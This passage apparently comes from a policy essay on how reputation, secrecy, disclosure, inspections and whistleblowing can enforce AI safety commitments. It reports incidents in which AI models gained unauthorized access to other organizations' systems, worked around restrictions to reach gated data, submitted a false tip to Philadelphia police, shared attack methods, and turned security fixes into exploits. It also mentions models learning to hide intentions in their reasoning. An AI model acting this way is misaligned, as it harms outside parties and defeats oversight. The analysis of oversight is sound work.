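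The measured lag of open models behind closed ones depends partly on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private results may be more accurate, because developers can fit their models to a public test, deliberately or not. On any of these estimates, a precaution that only the leading closed developers take will keep a dangerous capability out of general circulation for less than a year.

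Reputation can still help enforce safety norms when a few more open-weight developers enter the field. Moonshot and DeepSeek have names, customers and investors. According to Interconnects, users concentrate heavily on a few open models even though many are available, so the companies that matter most are still easy to list.

The people who download the models are harder to hold to account. Greif's merchants and the users of the merchant court could punish a cheat because they knew who he was. Someone who strips the safeguards from a published model on a private computer is anonymous, so he has no reputation to lose. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A criminal who copied the method would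 leave no record for others to consult.

Observers may judge open-weight developers as a group. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* (Takács, Gross et al., 2021) cites studies in which reputation scores no longer supported cooperation when they applied to groups instead of individuals. If customers and governments treat every Chinese open-weight developer as careless, a careful one gets no reputational benefit from its care.

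Moonshot's conduct suggests that a norm can nonetheless reach a newcomer. In October 2026 it removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot accepted the lower score while competing with Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta for the lead among open-weight models, which Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to win.

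Moonshot's sacrifice was modest. The removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, which had scored 33%, and users can train a published model on the missing material themselves. Moonshot's motives are also unclear. If it does the same again after losing customers to a less careful rival, that will be better evidence that it has adopted the norm.

The practical way to deal with anonymous users is to make identifiable companies responsible instead. The developer can act before it publishes the weights, as Moonshot did. Companies that rent out computers can act afterwards, because the largest open models need more memory than a home computer has. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.5 terabytes even at half a byte each, so most people who want to run it will have to rent machines from a company that knows who is paying. This helps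 only for a while, because models that run on consumer hardware soon catch up. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that they matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

### Companies that others cannot do without

A boycott also works only if the people boycotting a company can do without it. A Maghribi merchant could usually hire another agent, and an agent who became a merchant needed agents of his own. If replacing a dishonest agent had cost a merchant more than keeping him, the boycott would have failed even though everyone knew what the agent had done.

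Suppose a careless developer's model is worth 10 a year to a business. If the next-best model is worth 9, the business loses only 1 by leaving and may do so on principle. If the next-best is worth 4, it loses 6 by leaving and will probably stay and complain. Open-weight models can therefore strengthen reputation by giving customers an alternative, even though they can also weaken it by putting dangerous capabilities in the hands of anonymous users. A business that uses AI to sort invoices can switch to a model three months behind the frontier and hardly notice. A business that needs the newest capabilities would lose more by switching, and according to Interconnects, the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

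The same dependence exists further up the supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips that American developers use, although Google also designs its own. A small laboratory that disapproved of Nvidia's conduct could do little about it, but Nvidia could refuse to supply a careless laboratory. While chips are scarce, Nvidia could sell the same chips to another customer and lose almost nothing, so it would not have the usual reason for leaving the punishment to somebody else.

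Cloud companies have similar power, but some of them compete with their customers. By 2025 Anthropic was renting computing power from Google, which was both an investor and a direct rival. If Google cut off a developer and cited safety, observers would have to decide whether it was enforcing a norm or removing a competitor. Buyers can abuse their power too, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests.

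This kind of inequality makes norms bind the weaker party more tightly. A chip maker can discipline a start-up, but the start-up has no comparable power over the chip maker. Only a few actors could refuse to work with a dominant company without serious harm to themselves, mainly governments, other very large companies, and the researchers and engineers it most needs. Small customers could join them by buying as a group, provided they stayed within antitrust law.

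A dominant company can also spread good conduct. Takács and colleagues describe models in which cooperation does better when a few actors have many more connections than the rest, partly because others copy them. Similarly, in the Big Man model, a prestigious leader's example could make even large teams more cooperative. Both effects depend on the most connected actor already being careful, and other actors have little power to force it to be.

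### When the prize grows

If the AI market grows tenfold, and the gain from breaking a promise and the loss after exposure both grow tenfold with it, cheating becomes no more attractive, because the result of the earlier inequality does not change.

A growing market can even strengthen a company's incentive to be honest, because losing its good name today means missing out on a larger business later. The table shows the lowest chance of detection that deters the company, using the same numbers as the example of secretly skipped tests: a gain of 10, a loss of 5 in the first year after exposure, and a discount factor of 0.9.

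| | Business stays the same size | Business grows by 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| No prospect of a decisive lead | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 20% chance each year that someone gains one | 0.78 | 0.68 |

In the first row, growth nearly halves the detection rate needed. Growth helps much less in the second row, because the company may never need its reputation in the larger market. A bigger prize therefore weakens reputation most when it includes a decisive lead.

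This is a reason to divide the prize where possible. Suppose the gain of 10 builds up evenly over a year of training on rented computers. If the cloud company releases computing power every three months, and only after checking that the developer has run its tests, a developer that cheats can gain about 2.5 before the next check. With a 20% yearly chance of a decisive lead and no market growth, the detection rate needed to deter the developer then falls from 0.78 to about 0.19.

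Supplying computing power in instalments works less well if most of the gain comes at the end. A developer might comply for three quarters and cut corners in the fourth, when the model is nearly finished and a rival is about to release its own. The supplier would need to make the last check the strictest and withhold enough computing power that the developer could not finish without it.

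## How secrecy weakens reputation

The leading eight, the rules that keep cooperation stable despite errors, rely on everyone having the same opinion of each company. Secrecy makes such agreement unlikely, because people who see only part of what a company does have to guess the rest and may guess differently.

### How one mistake divides three companies

In 2018 Hilbe and colleagues simulated players who judged one another privately, missed some acts and misread others. The social norms known as the "leading eight" failed to sustain cooperation under these conditions. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) uses an example of three people who start on good terms to show how this failure begins.

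Suppose A, B and C are AI companies. B shares a testing method with A, but C wrongly believes that B left out the important part. When B later asks C for help, C refuses. A and B know B did nothing wrong, so they consider the refusal unjustified and think less of C. If A then refuses to help C, C will think less of A too.

| | A's opinion of B and C | B's opinion of A and C | C's opinion of A and B |
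|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Good, good | Good, good | Good, good |
| C misjudges B | Good, good | Good, good | Good, bad |
| C refuses to help B | Good, bad | Good, bad | Good, bad |
| A refuses to help C | Good, bad | Good, bad | Bad, bad |

All three companies followed the standing rule in good faith, yet one mistake turned four of the six opinions bad.

Stern judging spreads mistakes faster, because observers who follow it also condemn anyone who helps a supposed violator. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) gives a formula for the extreme case in which opinions are independent, so one observer's opinion of a company can't be used to predict another's. The table applies the formula to observers who assign the wrong reputation 10% of the time.

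| | Rule-followers in good standing | Companies that never help in good standing |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares one opinion (either rule) | 90% | 18% |
| Independent opinions, standing | 75% | 30% |
| Independent opinions, stern judging | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, a good reputation says nothing about how a company behaves.

Standing does better, but when opinions are independent, a company can't tell which recipients its observers consider violators. With the numbers in the table, helping anyone raises its chance of being in good standing by 60 percentage points. If good standing adds 6 to its payoff and helping subtracts 2, the company gains by helping everyone, including violators, so nobody punishes them. Murase and Hilbe prove that no cooperative rule is stable when opinions are fully independent.

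Real observers usually see some of the same events. In Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's model, everyone watches every act but judges it separately. The rule called standing can be stable if the sacrifice involved in helping is neither too large nor too small relative to the benefit, but stern judging, which condemns anyone who helps someone with a bad reputation, is never stable. Customers with incomplete evidence should therefore be slow to condemn a company just for working with a suspected violator.

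### Grades, generosity and shared verdicts

One way to limit the harm from misjudged acts is to replace the labels "good" and "bad" with a score. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023), each observer adds a point for a good act, subtracts one for a bad act, and cooperates with anyone whose score is at least zero. A company with 4 points keeps its good standing after one misjudged act and loses it only after five. With this scoring, four of the "leading eight" strategies achieved cooperation rates well above 75%, even when observers misread 10% of acts. However, a company with a high score can break several promises before anyone stops working with it, which is dangerous if one breach could be catastrophic.

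Generosity does little to correct mistaken reputations and can make them less accurate. In *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) simulated a mixed population in which observers misread 5% of acts. Players who followed one of the leading eight strategies wrongly considered each other bad 11.6% of the time, because misread acts led to further mistakes. When they forgave 5% of bad acts at random, that figure rose to 12.5%, and the share of constant cheats considered good rose from 7.5% to 13.9%. Forgiving at random creates new disagreements, since one observer forgives an act that another condemns. Helping a few players in bad standing while still considering them bad reduced the mistakes only slightly.

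Sharing information is a more direct remedy. Murase and Hilbe show that cooperation becomes easier to sustain as observers exchange opinions or see the same events. A public register of broken safety promises could have this effect. However, observers can agree on a wrong verdict, and an error in the register would damage a company's reputation with every customer at once.

Gossip also gives people a chance to lie. Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016), in *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated players who asked one another about third parties. At the start, 80% of them told the truth. Cooperation survived in 96 of 1,700 simulations under the reputation rule called standing, and in none of 1,700 under the rule called stern judging. Once enough players lied, nobody could tell whom to trust, and cheating took over.

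This model has no penalty for lying, so its results mainly show what happens when nobody punishes dishonesty. California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risks provides one such penalty. A customer group could add another by ignoring anyone it had caught spreading a false accusation.

### What outsiders cannot see

A company can use a new model internally for months before releasing it. One of the models behind the break-in at Hugging Face was unreleased, so customers could not have tested it themselves.

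Outsiders also have difficulty judging how well a company protects its model weights, and companies disclosed less about this than about any other subject in the White House scorecard. Even a long record without a known theft is weak evidence of good security, because skilled spies try to avoid detection.

Companies closely guard their training methods because these help them compete, but some of the methods matter for safety. For example, many researchers think developers should not train a model to make its written reasoning look harmless, because the model might learn to hide its intentions. An outsider with only the finished model can hardly tell whether a company did this.

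Near misses are the easiest events to hide, since they have no victim. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that OpenAI researchers traced the Hugging Face break-in back to early May, when AI agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for each other in an internal software repository. The agents later shared partial methods of attack there. If outsiders had known about the notes in May, two months before the break-in, they could have asked what OpenAI was doing about them.

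Sometimes the company itself doesn't know about an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

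### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

METR also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a company whose models improve faster has less time to test each one. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data and kept the right to remove confidential information from the published results.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed which important evidence it could and could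 not discuss.

Anthropic's public statements were less complete than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August said the acceleration was still below a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

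A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

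Byrne has the better argument on this narrow point, provided the committee can keep a secret, because Anthropic's reason for secrecy concerns rival developers, not legislators. But every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and legislators may have less practice than METR at protecting technical secrets.

Outsiders can't tell whether a redaction is justified without seeing what it removed, much as they can't easily tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. They have to rely on METR's reputation. METR's earlier work shows that this much secrecy isn't inevitable. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR reported no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. The study was about the risk of misbehaving AI agents, and discussing that probably reveals less to competitors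 than discussing the methods that make research faster.

Critics should also remember that Anthropic gave METR access. If only the companies that admit evaluators get headlines about redactions, companies will learn to keep evaluators out.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled out a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, 81 days later. They then found it in their records, marked as spam.

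Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after telling the police. The report describes four kinds of behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It does not name the affected organizations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly because they asked not to be named. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

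The police, who were the injured party in this case, could have complained much earlier if they had known. A false tip could also have wasted detectives' time if nobody had marked it as spam.

A delay of less than three months hardly weakens deterrence by itself, but a delay of years can. In the earlier example of secretly skipped tests, cheating gained a company 10, and exposure brought later losses worth 45. If those losses start five years later, they are worth about 27 today, and the detection rate needed to deter the company rises from 0.22 to 0.38. If there is also a 20% chance each year that someone gains a decisive lead, a one-year delay makes cheating profitable even when exposure is certain.

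### The unpublished US framework

In August 2026 the White House met leading AI companies to present a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. Nolan reports that the companies agreed to it but that the administration did not plan to publish it. Developers could reportedly give the government a model for up to 30 days. A June order had already allowed the government to classify the tests that determine which models the framework covers, and had left the final decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

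The government has good reason to hide some test questions. A published test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks could teach attackers something, and developers could train their models to pass it. But a list of a company's duties is much less sensitive. If customers don't know which models the framework covers, they can't tell whether a company that releases a model without a review has broken its promise.

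The secrecy also affects companies that aren't involved. According to Nolan's sources, the framework seemed to leave out open-weight models, and some open-weight developers feared that customers would prefer models with government approval. A developer can't earn that approval if it doesn't know how to apply. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian agency in charge, argued that people should be able to see and question this kind of oversight.

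### When good reasons for secrecy protect careless companies

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why a company might reveal the truth about itself even if nobody forces it to. Suppose four AI companies have security that customers would value at 10, 8, 4 and 2 if they knew about it, and that each company can prove its own figure. If all stay silent, customers assume the average, which is 6. The best company reveals its 10 to avoid being undervalued, which lowers the average of the rest and gives the next-best company reason to reveal its 8. Eventually only the worst company is silent, and customers infer from its silence that its security is the worst.

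This stops working when disclosure is harmful in itself, for example because it helps thieves or rivals.

| What a company loses by disclosing | Companies that disclose | What customers assume about the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Those worth 10, 8 and 4 | 2 |
| 3 | Those worth 10 and 8 | 3 |
| 6 | None | 6 |

In the last row, every company has a legitimate reason to say nothing. A company that is silent for a bad reason can always cite a legitimate one, so customers treat the most careless company as average.

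The best remedy is to make disclosure less harmful. An inspector can study a company's security in private and publish only a grade, which gives customers the information they need without revealing much to thieves. This works only if the inspector is independent of the company, which the White House accord does not yet ensure.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Governments can hide much more than companies can. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

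The Soviet Union was one of the first countries to sign the Biological Weapons Convention, but soon afterwards it expanded its weapons programme behind Biopreparat, an organization that presented itself as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. In fact the United States had ended its offensive programme, but without inspections it had no convincing way to show this.

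In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American officials suspected the laboratory, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who studied the outbreak, at first found the meat explanation plausible. His team showed that the victims had lived or worked downwind of the laboratory only after visiting the city in the 1990s.

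The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and described the programme after defecting to Britain in 1989. Even then, the British and American governments first raised it privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, because they valued his cooperation on other issues. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Reputation failed at two points in this case. For years other governments could not be sure of the breach, and when two of them became sure, they had reasons to keep it quiet.

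Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger commercial and defence secrets. Any proposal to inspect AI laboratories will meet the same two objections.

### What inspectors could check

Inspectors can identify a large AI data centre more easily than a biological weapons laboratory, which can look like a vaccine factory. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips may need about 150 megawatts of power, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. In 2025 Epoch AI began publishing estimates of the capacity of large data centres, based on satellite images and public documents such as building permits. In December of that year, Nvidia said it had built optional software to help customers confirm where their chips are.

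Such methods can show roughly how much computing power a site has, but not what the site uses that power for. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six approaches that could eventually reveal more. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. The approaches are largely independent, so if a government defeated one, another might still catch it. Much of the technology still needs development.

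Inspectors could protect a developer's secrets by checking only a sample of its work. The developer would declare what its chips had done and keep a sealed record of each short piece of work. Inspectors would pick some pieces at random and repeat them on a secure computer that reports only whether the result matches the declaration. If 1% of the work breaks the rules, checking 300 random pieces has a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, and the inspectors would learn almost nothing about the rest of the work.

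Sampling covers only chips that inspectors know about, so they would also need to look for undeclared ones. It works best for rules about quantities, such as a limit on the computing power used for training, since inspectors can't tell from a chip whether a company's staff took a worrying test result seriously.

Inspectors need to read documents and interview people to answer questions like that. There is a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a country cover sensitive equipment and remove confidential papers during a surprise inspection, but requires it to make a reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance for AI companies. The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that companies already allow, and the highest would be strong enough to support a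 treaty between states.

### Whistleblowers and incident reports

A company that hides a broken promise depends on the silence of everyone who knows. Suppose ten employees know that the company skipped its safety tests, and each has a 2% chance per year of telling someone outside. The secret then has an 18% chance of getting out each year. If legal protection raises each employee's chance to 5%, the chance of a leak rises to 40% per year, well above the 22% that was enough to deter the company in the earlier example.

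The Soviet programme shows that secrecy depends heavily on what happens to people who talk. If each of its 30,000 workers had even a one in 10,000 chance per year of exposing it, the chance of exposure in any given year would have been 95%. The secret lasted well over a decade because most workers knew only a small part of the programme and had good reason to fear the police.

California's SB 53 forbids large developers to punish certain employees for reporting catastrophic dangers or violations of the law to the authorities or to managers who can act. It also requires an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection against punishment covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so an ordinary engineer who notices a problem may have to rely on general laws. It also doesn't cover an employee who goes straight to a journalist. Since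 August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower rules have protected people who report violations of the AI Act.

Whistleblowers can be mistaken or hold a grudge. An agency that investigates before publishing protects a company from false accusations, but if it never publishes its findings, customers can't respond to them.

Mandatory incident reports put less of a burden on individuals. In September 2026, a House of Commons committee wrote to the British government to ask what reporting rules applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face and whether those rules were adequate (House of Commons, 2026). Another committee planned to question the companies. UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists the events that committee had in mind, including deceptive behaviour by models and evidence that human control may be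 failing. That list would cover many near misses that the California and New York laws probably leave out.

American pilots can report near misses, including their own mistakes, to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Pilots therefore have a reason to be frank, but passengers can't use the reports to choose an airline. AI companies could report near misses without their names attached, but report under their own names when a model has harmed or intruded on somebody else.

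Companies could adopt several of these remedies now. They could publish near misses, let evaluators examine internal models, show redacted evidence to legislators in confidence, and promise never to enforce agreements that stop former employees from criticizing them. Only law can impose the same duties on a company that refuses, give employees a right to compensation if their employer retaliates, or protect a company that reports a near miss from being fined for it. The law could also require governments to publish the rules they agree on with companies, while keeping the test questions secret.

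Even good national whistleblower laws aren't enough to assure one state that another is keeping its commitments. An American law can't protect an engineer in Beijing, and Chinese officials would have little reason to trust American employees to expose their own government's secret projects. A treaty would therefore have to rely more on chip monitoring and inspections, which both governments would first have to allow.
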